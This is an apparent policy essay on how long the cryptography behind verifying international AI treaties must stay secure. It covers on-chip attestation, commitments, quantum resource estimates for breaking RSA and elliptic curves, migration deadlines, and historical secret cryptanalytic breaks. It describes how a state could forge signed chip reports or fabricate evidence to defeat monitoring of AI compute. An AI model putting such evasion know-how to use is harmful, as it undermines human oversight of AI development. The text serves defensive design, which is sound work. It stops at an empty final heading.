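# Keeping the cryptography of AI treaty verification secure for decades

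## What treaty verification asks of cryptography, and for how long

In arms control, verification is how the parties to an agreement check one another's compliance. For nuclear weapons, it relied mostly on satellites and inspectors. An agreement on artificial intelligence would limit computation, and from outside the building a forbidden computation looks the same as a permitted one. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that satellite images show roughly how large a data centre is, but very little about what its chips are doing. Many proposals therefore rely on evidence from the hardware itself, and use cryptography to make that evidence believable without exposing the computation itself.

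Cryptography uses mathematics to keep data secret and to show where it came from and that nobody has changed it. Nearly all of its guarantees depend on problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time, such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Once someone finds a way to break a cryptographic scheme, it fails everywhere at once, and the finder may keep quiet about it. By comparison, seals on warhead containers fail one at a time, and an inspector can often see the damage. Since a treaty can run for decades, its designers have to know how long each scheme must stay secure.

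No AI treaty with this kind of verification exists. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). More ambitious texts are only proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training, track chips and check their use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation.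 The newest study of the American-Chinese case, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), finds that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others and that more testing is needed.

### One check, from the chip to the verdict

Nobody yet runs a check of this kind between rival states, but there are published designs for its parts. Suppose a treaty caps the computation that any party may use to train a single model. State A, the prover, owns a data centre. State B, the verifier, wants to confirm that A stayed under the cap, but A will not let B see its models, data or code.

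*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) places a small separate processor, called a guarantee processor, beside every AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor receives a pair of keys at the factory. The private key never leaves it, and the public key goes into a registry that both states can read. The two keys are mathematically linked, and the arrangement depends on nobody being able to work out the private key from the public one. The private key and the code that the factory fixes in the chip together form the root of trust.

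The processor first counts operations and, at random moments, takes a snapshot of the AI chip's memory. The snapshots are too large and too secret to send, so the processor runs each one through a *hash function*, which turns data of any size into a short string (384 bits for SHA-384). Changing one bit of the snapshot gives a completely different string, and nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same string. The string is therefore a *commitment*, which fixes A's data without showing it. The commitment is binding because A cannot later produce a different snapshot that gives the same string. To make it hiding as well, the processor mixes a random value into the data before hashing. Otherwise, B could guess likely contents and test each guess.

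The next step is a report containing the chip's identity, a hash of its firmware, the operation count, the commitments and a random number that B sent a moment earlier. The processor adds a *signature*, a value it computes from the report and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody without the private key can make one. A report signed this way is an *attestation*. B's random number stops A from resending an innocent report from last month. *Post-Quantum and Blockchain-Based Attestation for Trusted FPGAs in B5G Networks* (2025) guards reprogrammable chips in telecoms networks against such replay in the same way.

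The report then crosses a network on which third countries may be listening, so the processor applies two kinds of *encryption*. A symmetric cipher such as AES-256, which uses the same secret key at both ends, handles the bulk of the data because it is fast. *Technical Options* estimates that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between Nvidia H100 chips takes about 3% of the chip's computing power. The two ends first establish the shared key with a public-key method, either *key encapsulation* or an older exchange such as Diffie-Hellman. In the protocol that *Technical Options* gives for a cluster of chips, each guarantee processor generates a random session key and sends it to the approved recipients encrypted with their public keys, so the secrecy of everything AES then encrypts depends on this public-key step.

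B decrypts the report and checks the signature, the random number and the firmware hash. B now knows that a genuine chip made the report, but not whether the memory snapshots came from a permitted training run. The designs differ in how they check this. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. A brings the original data there, and the machines confirm that it matches the commitments, run B's tests on it and release only the result. In *Technical Options*, the guarantee processor can do the checking itself and sign a certificate stating the result.

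B could also accept a *zero-knowledge proof*. A computes, from the committed data, a string that convinces B of a statement ("the run behind this model used fewer operations than the cap") and reveals nothing else. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), existing systems can certify that a committed model produced a given output, that every step of a training run used the committed data and weights, or that the training had some particular property. They are expensive. Their attraction for a treaty is that B need not trust A's machines at all. Harack and colleagues treat some proofs of this kind as the one major exception to the rule that a digital claim is only as good as all the hardware and software underneath it. (The exception covers the computation. If the operation count came from a chip, B still has to trust the chip for the count.)

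Both states then file everything: encrypted reports, signatures, unopened commitments, proofs.

### What a quantum computer would break

RSA, a classical scheme widely used for signatures and encryption, depends on factoring being hard. Its public key contains a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find them by using a repeating pattern. For *N* = 15, repeatedly multiplying by 7 and keeping only the remainder after division by 15 gives 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. The number halfway through the cycle is 4, and its neighbours, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. With larger numbers, the neighbours usually only share a factor with *N*, which is easy to extract, and if one multiplier fails, another will work.

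For the 617-digit numbers in common use, the list is so long that no ordinary computer could follow it until it repeats. A quantum computer can prepare a state that covers an enormous range of steps at once and make them interfere, so that a measurement reveals the length of the repeat. In elliptic-curve schemes, the private key is the number of times one must add a point on a curve to itself to reach another point. That problem also contains a repeating pattern, which Shor's algorithm can find. Longer keys are a poor defence because the attacker's work grows only with roughly the cube of the key length. Doubling the length of an RSA key makes the attack about eight times harder, but it also makes signing about eight times slower.

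AES and the standard hash functions have no known pattern of this kind, so an attacker is left with search. Lov Grover found in 1996 that a quantum computer can search *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps. AES-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, so Grover's algorithm needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, one after another. At a billion steps a second, which is a generous assumption, that would take about 10²² years, and using a million machines would make it only a thousand times faster. For SHA-384, finding an input that matches a given hash takes about 2¹⁹² steps. A cheat who wants to open one commitment in two ways needs only to find any two inputs with the same hash, which is easier, but the best known quantum method still takes about 2¹²⁸ steps and an impractical amount of memory. Both AES-256 and SHA-384 therefore remain usable.

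In A's data centre, a large quantum computer would break the public-key steps. An attacker could take a chip's public key from the registry, compute the private key and sign any report. *AMORT-V1* (2026), a study of attestation for industrial controllers, also concludes that a verifier cannot detect tampering once signatures can be forged. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard protection of the private key as the main security issue for chips that report their own location, because a thief who extracted the key could fake the location. Extracting keys means opening enclosures one chip at a time, whereas Shor's algorithm would let an attacker compute the key of any chip in the registry without touching it. The chips' owner probably has the most to gain from forgery, since it would want the reports to show low operation counts.

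Encrypted messages would also become readable. AES would remain secure, but an eavesdropper who had recorded a session could recover its key from the opening key exchange and decrypt the messages. Replacements for the vulnerable schemes exist, including the three US standards that *QCIVET* (2026) lists (FIPS 203, 204 and 205).

### How long each protection has to last

Encryption has to keep information secret for as long as it is sensitive. If a cipher or its key exchange is broken in 2045, anyone who kept a copy of the messages it protected in 2027 can read them. Intelligence agencies do keep such copies, a practice called *harvest now, decrypt later*. Upgrading the encryption later doesn't protect copies that others already hold. The lasting secrecy of a report that reveals the design of a military model therefore depends on the key exchange used to send it.

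A signature has to be secure whenever someone relies on it, which within one system can be seconds or many years after signing. When B checks a fresh report against a fresh random number, the signature matters for only a few seconds, and the check remains valid even if the scheme is broken ten years later. A key that approves firmware has to stay secure for as long as the chip runs, because the chip relies on it at every startup and update. The signature on an archived report has to be secure on the day of a dispute. Suppose B accuses A in 2045 of having broken the cap in 2028 and produces the signed record. If anyone can compute the chip's private key by then, A can claim that B forged the record last week, and the signature alone can't prove which of them is lying.

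A proof has to be *sound* when the verifier accepts it, meaning that nobody can prove a false statement at that time. If B checked a proof in 2028, when nobody could cheat, a method of cheating discovered in 2045 does not make the statement false. B can keep its conclusion, although it will have trouble persuading a third party who sees only the old file. But B has to be right that cheating was impossible in 2028. If A had a secret method by then, A could get B to accept a false statement. The zero-knowledge property keeps A's information secret, so it has to hold for as long as that information must stay secret.

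Commitments fall under both rules because they must hide their contents for as long as those contents are sensitive, and bind A to them until A opens the commitment. No ordinary commitment can do both against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If a commitment reveals nothing about its contents, it must be consistent with several different contents, and a powerful enough prover could find a second one and open the commitment to that. A designer therefore has to choose which property should hold unconditionally and which may rest on a computationally hard problem. Hiding is usually the greater concern for records that stay sealed for decades, but binding matters more where A has a strong motive to change its story.

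### Treaties, chips and standards

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) names the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and START as agreements that a future AI treaty might emulate. Their lifetimes, and that of the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, give an idea of how long a verification system might have to last.

| | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
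| Non-Proliferation Treaty | in force 1970 | none; extended indefinitely in 1995 | 56 years so far |
| INF Treaty | signed 1987, in force 1988 | US withdrawal, 2019 | 31 years |
| START | signed 1991, in force 1994 | expired 2009 | 15 years |
| AI chip in service | | | a few years |
| DSA, a US signature standard | 1994 | dropped for new signatures, 2023 | 29 years |
| ECDSA, its elliptic-curve successor | US federal standard from 2000 | still in use | 26 years so far |

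On these figures, a public-key standard lasts about as long as a treaty, but some treaties last longer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is older than public-key cryptography, which Diffie and Hellman introduced in 1976. The key sizes people choose under a standard can also become insecure while the standard is still in use. If the negotiators of the INF Treaty had relied on 512-bit RSA keys, a common size at the time, those keys would have been breakable by 1999, when researchers factored one using ordinary computers. The treaty lasted another twenty years.

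*Article VI: AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty, puts the lifecycle of chips at typically only a few years. Each new generation could be given better algorithms, but the lead times are long. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip verification mechanisms, and four more years for them to spread widely. A signature scheme that engineers choose at the start of that process would be five and a half to eight years old before most chips had it, and over a decade old when the last of those chips retired. Chips might also stay in use for more than a few years, because that figure is a commercial lifetime and owners would probably run old chips for longer under a treaty that restricted new ones. The signed reports will still exist after the chip is retired in any case.

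### Durability in the published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the verification measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include on-chip verification and four include cryptographic proof of training, so how long the cryptography lasts matters for at least half of the proposals. The paper's subject is how enforcement weakens over time, but the weakening it measures comes from cheaper computation rather than from aging cryptography. It defines an enforcement breaking point as a level of computing power below which a measure stops working.

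Harack and colleagues discuss quantum computers in the most depth, in the notes to their report. They expect the cryptographic concepts they use to carry over, with post-quantum replacements for individual algorithms, at a cost that is minor compared with that of the AI systems. They also warn of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which a rival records encrypted traffic to decrypt once it has the means, and note that quantum-resistant encryption is available but the most common schemes are not resistant. They suggest committing to the same data with several hash functions in parallel, so that the commitment stays binding if one of them fails. This advice is sensible for a running system that can be changed, but it helps less with traffic that a rival has already recorded or a key that nobody can replace.

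*Technical Options* covers this in one line of a list of requirements: the guarantee processor's public-key cryptography is "ideally quantum secure". A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes firmware updates that approvers sign and that expire after a set time. These updates could also deliver new algorithms. The paper also describes a political risk, that every device may lock down if the parties cannot agree on the next update.

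Other work on AI treaty verification mostly leaves out quantum computers and ageing algorithms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification, but the list of open research problems in its summary includes neither. Scher and Thiergart's executive summary lists the core difficulties as algorithmic progress, distributed training, the classification of chip activity and threats from highly capable AI. The executive summary of *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists the limitations as invasiveness, imperfect detection and immaturity. Harack's essay doesn't discuss quantum attack or the replacement of algorithms, although its example depends on commitments throughout. These omissions are understandable, because chips that would withstand a determined state do not exist yet,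 and that looks like the more urgent problem. In general international law, *Q Day and the international legal order* (2026) finds that instruments such as the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and the Wassenaar export-control arrangement cover quantum-enabled risks only partly and indirectly.

The neglect matters most where a design's cryptography can't be changed after the chip is made. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing about 10,000 small security blocks across an AI chip, each of which lets its part of the chip work only under a valid licence. The blocks check licences with ECDSA, which needs roughly 9,000 logic gates per block, so together they take up about 0.5% of the chip. The public key is stored in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes in the wiring. A party with a large quantum computer could derive the matching private key and issue itself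 licences for every such chip, and the only fix would be to replace the chips.

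## Estimating when quantum computers could break today's schemes

Nobody knows when a quantum computer will break elliptic curves, but a treaty designer can set a deadline without knowing. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reduced the problem to three lengths of time. Let *x* be the years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to move to new algorithms, and *z* the years until a machine can break the old ones. There is a problem if

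*x* + *y* > *z*.

The first two terms are added because a system keeps using the old scheme until the migration ends. It sends the last vulnerable message in year *y*, and that message has to stay secret for another *x* years. The parties have some control over *x* and *y* but none over *z*, which depends on how large a machine the attack needs and how soon someone can build it.

### The machine that the attack needs

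A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, and good hardware makes an error about once in a thousand operations. Shor's algorithm needs millions or billions of operations without a mistake, so the machine has to spread each *logical qubit* over many *physical qubits* and constantly check them for errors. The best-understood method, the surface code, uses a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours. Holding one logical qubit in a grid with 25 data qubits on a side takes 1,249 physical qubits, including those used to check for errors. Researchers measure the length of an attack in Toffoli gates, a three-qubit logical operation that accounts for most of the running time.

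The usual reference point is *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), by Gidney at Google. In 2019, he and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in eight hours. In the 2025 paper, he estimates that fewer than a million could do it in less than a week, on the same assumptions: qubits connected only to their neighbours, an error rate of 0.1%, one microsecond per round of error checking, and ten microseconds for the control system to react to a measurement.

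Most of the saving comes from never holding a 2,048-bit number in the machine. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) gives a small example of this. To find the remainder of 3⁶ after division by 35, a computer can multiply 9 (which is 3²) by 11 (the remainder of 3⁴). It can store the product, 99, as its remainders after division by 13 and by 17, which are 8 and 14, because no other number below 221 gives that pair. For RSA-2048, Gidney uses about 25,000 primes of 22 bits each, works through them one at a time in the same few qubits, and keeps only the leading digits of the result. This takes more gates, about 6.5 billion compared with 3 billion in 2019.

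Papers from 2026 cut the number of physical qubits needed again, mainly by replacing the surface code. In *The Pinnacle Architecture*, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) pack many logical qubits into one block of a denser code. They estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take under 100,000 physical qubits and about a month, assuming Gidney's error rate and speed. Their codes need connections between distant qubits. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Google researchers Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) doubt that such a machine would be easier to build than one using the surface code, because every qubit would need ten connections and nobody has simulated the codes extensively or found efficient ways to decode their errors.

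In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), most of them at the French company Alice & Bob, give a still lower estimate of 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit that suppresses one of the two kinds of quantum error (flips between 0 and 1) in hardware, leaving the error-correcting code to handle the other. The 22,593 figure assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years between flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If it flipped about once an hour, the estimate would roughly double to 45,000 qubits. Sharma and Lau kept Gidney's hardware assumptions but improved the arithmetic, cutting the time to 2.7 days on just under a million qubits, or 16 hours on 3.2 million.

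Elliptic curves are easier targets than RSA because their keys are much shorter, and a chip designer short of space would normally choose them for signatures. Babbush and colleagues estimate the cost of two designs for breaking a 256-bit curve. One runs 90 million Toffoli gates on 1,200 logical qubits, and the other gets by with 70 million gates but needs 1,450 logical qubits. At ten microseconds per gate plus a 50% allowance, the attack would take 18 to 23 minutes on fewer than half a million physical qubits. Moving to a 384-bit curve would help very little. Breaking one would take about 1,700 logical qubits by their formula and, if the gate count grows with the cube of the key length, three to four times as many gates.

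They withheld the circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had them. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that an open design needing comparable resources followed about three months later, in June. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes a public contest in which more than a hundred participants, many of them using AI coding agents, made over 400 accepted improvements to the central step of the attack in about eight weeks. By November, entries had cut that step's resource use, measured as qubits times gates, by 86%. That month, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used circuits from the contest in a design that splits the attack into 102 shorter runs. The largest run is 3.87 times smaller than in a standard design, although the whole attack requires almost nine times the resources. An attacker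 who can wait could therefore use a less reliable machine.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | flat grid, 0.1% errors, 1 µs cycle |
| Sharma and Lau | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | 2.7 days | same |
| Webster and colleagues | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | about a month | same errors and speed, longer connections |
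| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | cat qubits, almost no flips |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit curve | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | flat grid, 0.1% errors, 1 µs cycle |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | about an hour | cat qubits, almost no flips |

Machines that use neutral atoms as qubits are much slower than those in the table. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each round of error checking takes a millisecond, a thousand times longer than on those machines. Its fastest design for breaking a 256-bit curve takes about ten days on some 26,000 atoms, and breaking RSA-2048 takes 97 days on about 102,000. Ten days is too slow for a thief trying to intercept a cryptocurrency payment, but fast enough for a state that wants to forge reports, because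 a chip's public key stays in the treaty's registry for years.

The qubit counts in these papers shouldn't be ranked against one another, because they describe different kinds of qubit. They also leave out some ordinary engineering problems. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, notes that Gidney's figure assumes a chip with no defective qubits. The reductions in the estimates come more or less independently from arithmetic, error correction and hardware design, and I see no sign that they have stopped. I would read the trend differently if only one group had found savings.

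### The machines of late 2026

The largest existing machines are far smaller than any of these. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to cryptocurrencies, puts the best hardware of mid-2026 at 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and the best demonstrations at a few dozen to about a hundred logical qubits. Cain and colleagues cite an array of 6,100 trapped atoms, compared with their requirement of 10,000, but nobody has computed with it. The largest fault-tolerant processing on atoms used about 500 of them.

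Progress in the autumn was mostly in reliability. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Quantinuum, which builds trapped-ion computers, reached a failure rate of 0.0005% on its Helios machine. In December the company announced a computation on Helios that used every type of logical operation a general algorithm needs, with ordinary processors identifying errors as it ran (Ur Rehman, 2026, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*). *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes a run on 70 logical qubits that no supercomputer could check in a reasonable time.

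An attack on a 256-bit curve is a much longer computation. It uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates, so there are about 10¹¹ places where an error could spoil the result, and the error rate at each has to be well below one in 10¹¹. Taken as a rate per operation, the Helios figure is one in 200,000, which is about 500,000 times too high. Larger error-correcting codes could close this gap, because errors fall exponentially with code size once the hardware's error rate is below a certain *threshold*. Each step up in code size then divides the remaining errors by roughly the ratio of the threshold to the hardware's error rate. Cain and colleagues say that atomic machines have run at half the threshold and could reach a tenth of it. Closing a gap of 500,000 would take 19 steps at half the threshold and six at a tenth.

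Some computer scientists think the effort to build a code-breaking quantum computer will fail. Recht (2026) observes in *Cryptopocalypse* that engineers have never factored a number above 15 on a quantum computer, and that RSA is still in use 32 years after Shor's result. But the factoring record is a poor gauge of progress, because Shor's algorithm achieves almost nothing until error correction works, and after that a moderately larger machine can attack a much larger number. A better gauge is the intermediate test that Pappalardo and colleagues propose, a 512-bit discrete-logarithm problem that ordinary computers can already solve. Solving it on a quantum computer would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes, and would use all the same components as the attack on RSA-2048. If a company passed that test in public, treaty parties would have good reason to bring their dates forward.

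### Forecasts and official deadlines

Growing from 1,200 qubits in 2026 to 500,000 in 2035 would require the largest machine to double in size about once a year. Reaching 30,000 cat qubits by then would require doubling about every two years. Either pace is possible, though not assured.

The companies are optimistic. Alice & Bob expects hardware to meet the requirements for breaking today's schemes in the early 2030s, and Quantinuum is aiming for a commercially useful fault-tolerant computer in 2029, according to 品傳媒's *量子新研究* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Project Eleven predicts a break as early as 2030 (Traders Union's *U.S. sets post-quantum migration deadlines for federal systems through 2031*), but it has a commercial interest in the subject. Independent specialists were more cautious when the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, surveyed 32 of them in 2024. Their average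 estimate was a 19% to 34% chance that a machine able to break RSA-2048 within a day would exist within ten years. However, the survey came before every estimate in the table above, and its one-day limit is stricter than necessary because someone cheating on a treaty could wait a month. A cautious designer could therefore reasonably plan around 2035, although it is not the most likely date according to the survey.

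Governments have set their deadlines earlier than that. Under a US executive order of June 22, 2026, federal agencies must move their high-value assets and high-impact systems to post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031 (The Hacker News, 2026). The previous government-wide target, set in 2022, was 2035. National security systems, which might well include treaty verification equipment, follow the National Security Agency's separate timetable, CNSA 2.0. New purchases must comply from January 1, 2027, and in December 2026 the agency urged owners and vendors to hurry (EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026)). CNSA 2.0 also requires firmware signing to use only the new algorithms by 2030, and most operating systems and cloud services to do so by 2033.

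Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to have a migration plan by 2028, to finish migrating their most important systems by 2031 and to finish the rest by 2035. Under the European Union's roadmap, member states should start by the end of 2026, protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030, and cover as much of the rest as is feasible by 2035. China is choosing its own algorithms. In February 2025 its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited proposals from around the world, but the call set no date for migration. Under a treaty between the United States and China, one side could therefore be bound to a domestic timetable that the other doesn't share.

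These dates are all for quantum attacks, but a classical attack could come sooner, as the undisclosed weaknesses reported in December 2026 suggest. Replacements carry their own risks, although the lattice result of November 2026 did not affect RSA (Ferreira, 2026, *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*).

### Working out the dates for a treaty signed in 2028

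Suppose the parties sign in 2028 and a machine capable of the attack arrives in 2035, so *z* is 7. Their records reveal the design of military models and stay sensitive for 25 years (*x*), and the migration takes 6 years (*y*). Six years is plausible for two rival states that have to agree on each step, since the American order allows agencies about four and a half years for key establishment and five and a half for signatures. Then *x* + *y* is 31, which is 24 more than *z*. A report sent in 2034, just before the migration ends, should stay secret until 2059, but anyone who recorded it can read it from 2035.

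Faster migration does not protect these records. Even with *y* at zero, *x* alone exceeds *z* by 18 years. In practice, zero migration time means that the system never sends a sensitive record under a classical scheme, in which case the inequality no longer applies. The parties would need post-quantum key encapsulation in place before the first report crosses the network.

Signatures on live reports are secure until a quantum computer can break the chip's elliptic-curve key, and forgeable from then until the chip is retired. If the break comes in 2035 and the chip stays in service until 2040, its owner could send false reports that pass every check during those five years.

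| Break arrives | Overshoot for records, 6-year migration | Years of forgeable reports, chip in service to 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 29 years | 10 |
| 2032 | 27 years | 8 |
| 2035 | 24 years | 5 |
| 2040 | 19 years | 0 |
| 2045 | 14 years | 0 |
| 2060 | none | 0 |

The uncertainty about *z* therefore matters much less for encryption than the argument between optimists and sceptics suggests. Someone who expects the break in 2045 should make the same choice as someone who expects it in 2030. Only a designer confident that no such machine will exist before 2059 could leave the old key exchange in place for six years. The choice for signatures, however, depends almost entirely on the forecast.

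### Whether replacing chips makes signatures less urgent

AI chips have short working lives, which is a reasonable argument for dealing with signatures later. A chip installed in 2028 would normally be scrapped by 2033 or so, and its successor could have a post-quantum key. Once the registry lists a chip as retired, forging its signature on a new report achieves nothing.

The lead times weaken this argument. By the estimates Ansari cites, a signature scheme that engineers chose in 2028 would reach most chips between mid-2033 and 2036. If they chose an elliptic-curve scheme, the 2035 break would arrive just as those chips became common. With five more years of service, the last of them would retire around 2040, so the chip in the table is an ordinary case. A treaty that restricts new chips gives states an incentive to run old ones for longer, and a state planning to cheat would have a further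 reason to keep old chips if it expected to be able to forge their reports.

Replacing chips helps even less if each new generation keeps the same root of trust. Manufacturers have good reasons to reuse a root, since a new one means new certificates, new factory procedures and new software for everyone who checks the reports. Intel's root certificate for SGX, its system for attesting to protected programs, dates from 2018, depends on a 256-bit elliptic curve and is valid until the end of 2049. It has already covered several generations of processors. An attacker who computed such a root key could certify chips that never existed, including ones supposedly from a generation designed after the key was broken.

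If a quantum computer is slow, breaking the manufacturer's root key is far more useful to an attacker than breaking individual chip keys. At ten days per key, one machine could break the keys of about 36 chips a year, which hardly matters in a data centre with 100,000 chips. Spending the same ten days on the root key would let the attacker forge signatures for all of them. Even at 23 minutes per key, a machine running all year would break only about 23,000 chip keys. The parties could slow an attacker further by changing chip keys often, but only if the new keys are signed with a post-quantum root key.

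The root therefore needs the earlier deadline, which the designer can find by counting back from the break. If every chip with a classical root has to retire by 2035 and chips last five years, the last one must enter service by 2030. Development takes 18 months to four years, so the deadline for choosing a post-quantum root falls between 2026 and mid-2028. If owners keep their chips for ten years, that deadline passed by mid-2023 at the latest.

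## Judging whether a rival can already break the agreed scheme

A quantum computer able to break elliptic-curve cryptography would be large and expensive, and the companies trying to build one announce most of their progress. A classical attack might need only new mathematics and a lot of ordinary processors. A state that found one could hide it for years, so each party to a treaty has to assume that the other may already have broken the agreed scheme.

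### What a secret break would allow, and what might reveal it

Suppose the parties use elliptic curves to exchange keys and sign reports, and one party can compute private keys from public ones. With only copies of the encrypted traffic, it could read the other side's records. It would decrypt them on its own computers, so the other side would have nothing to detect. It would reveal its ability only by acting on what it learned, and a careful party might never do so. During the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the American codebreaker Herbert Yardley and his staff read Tokyo's cables to its delegation. They learned that Japan would accept six tons of capital ships for every ten American tons, although its delegates were asking for seven. The American negotiators held out for six and got it. The Japanese public learned of the codebreaking in 1931, when Yardley described it in a book.

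A state that openly uses what it has decrypted can prompt its rival to change its encryption. In May 1927 the British government quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. Soviet diplomats then switched to one-time pads, which are unbreakable as long as no page is reused. A treaty party that decrypted something incriminating would therefore probably request an inspection and give some other reason. If its inspectors kept choosing the right building, the other side might become suspicious, but it couldn't tell from that alone whether its encryption had been broken or a spy had informed the inspectors.

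A party could also forge reports from its own chips. State A would run a forbidden training job, block the true reports and send false ones with low operation counts, answering State B's random numbers just as the chip would. The signatures would be valid, because A would use the chip's real private key. B would need other evidence to detect the forgery, such as a data centre that draws far more electricity than its reported work requires, or a chip whose internal counter doesn't match the reports when inspectors take it out of the rack.

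Finally, B could fabricate evidence against A by signing a report of a huge training run that never took place. A might be able to show that the chip was being repaired that week, or that the commitments in the report match nothing in its archive. But A would have to open its archive to prove the second point, and B could reply that A had deleted the originals.

### How long earlier secrets lasted

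In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published *differential cryptanalysis*, an attack on symmetric ciphers. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, looks for differences in the output that appear more often than chance would predict, and uses them to work out the key. Biham and Shamir noticed that DES, the American standard cipher since 1977, resisted the attack surprisingly well, and that small changes to its internal tables made it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM explained that the IBM team that designed DES had known the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. The team kept the attack secret at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), because publishing the design rules would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers. Engineers at the Japanese telephone company NTT, who didn't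 know about the attack, published a cipher called FEAL in 1987 that it breaks easily.

In 1970 James Ellis, an employee of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found the method now called RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found Diffie-Hellman key exchange the following year. Academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, but GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997. GCHQ had invented these methods rather than broken existing ones, and it made little use of them. Still, its work shows that a small group inside an agency can be years ahead in the mathematics on which a treaty would depend.

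The *Dual EC* random number generator probably contained a planted weakness. The US standards institute NIST published it in 2006 with two fixed points on an elliptic curve, without convincingly explaining where they came from. Whoever chose the points could have known a secret number linking them, which would let them predict all of the generator's later output from about 32 bytes of it. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007, but the generator stayed in the standard for another six years, until documents leaked by Edward Snowden pointed to the NSA and NIST withdrew its support. In 2012, an intruder got into the source code of the firewall maker Juniper and replaced one of the points, apparently taking over the back door. Juniper did not find the change until 2015. A party that planted a similar weakness in a treaty's standard could therefore lose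 control of it to a third country.

The most recent case is Flame, an espionage program that researchers discovered in May 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East. It posed as a Windows update, using a certificate forged in Microsoft's name through a *collision* in the old hash function MD5. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. Academics had published MD5 collisions in 2004 and used one to forge a certificate in 2008. But the Dutch cryptanalyst Marc Stevens examined Flame's certificate and found that its makers had used their own unpublished collision method. He could tell because a collision leaves a characteristic pattern in the file, even if only one of the two inputs survives. A forger who has computed a private key leaves no such pattern.

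| Secret | Known privately | Known publicly | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |
| Idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ, 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| Method now called RSA | GCHQ, 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Dual EC weakness | presumably by 2006 | suspected 2007, leaked documents 2013 | 1 to 7 years |
| Flame's MD5 method | by 2010 | 2012 | at least 2 years |

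Leads of 2 to 16 years are long enough to matter to a treaty, but the record is biased in two directions. It includes only secrets that came out, and those still hidden may have been kept for longer than any of these. It probably also makes such leads look more common than they were, because nobody writes histories of the years an agency spent failing to break a cipher. Far more people study cryptography now than in 1974, which should shorten leads, and AI systems now study it too.

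### The warnings of December 2026

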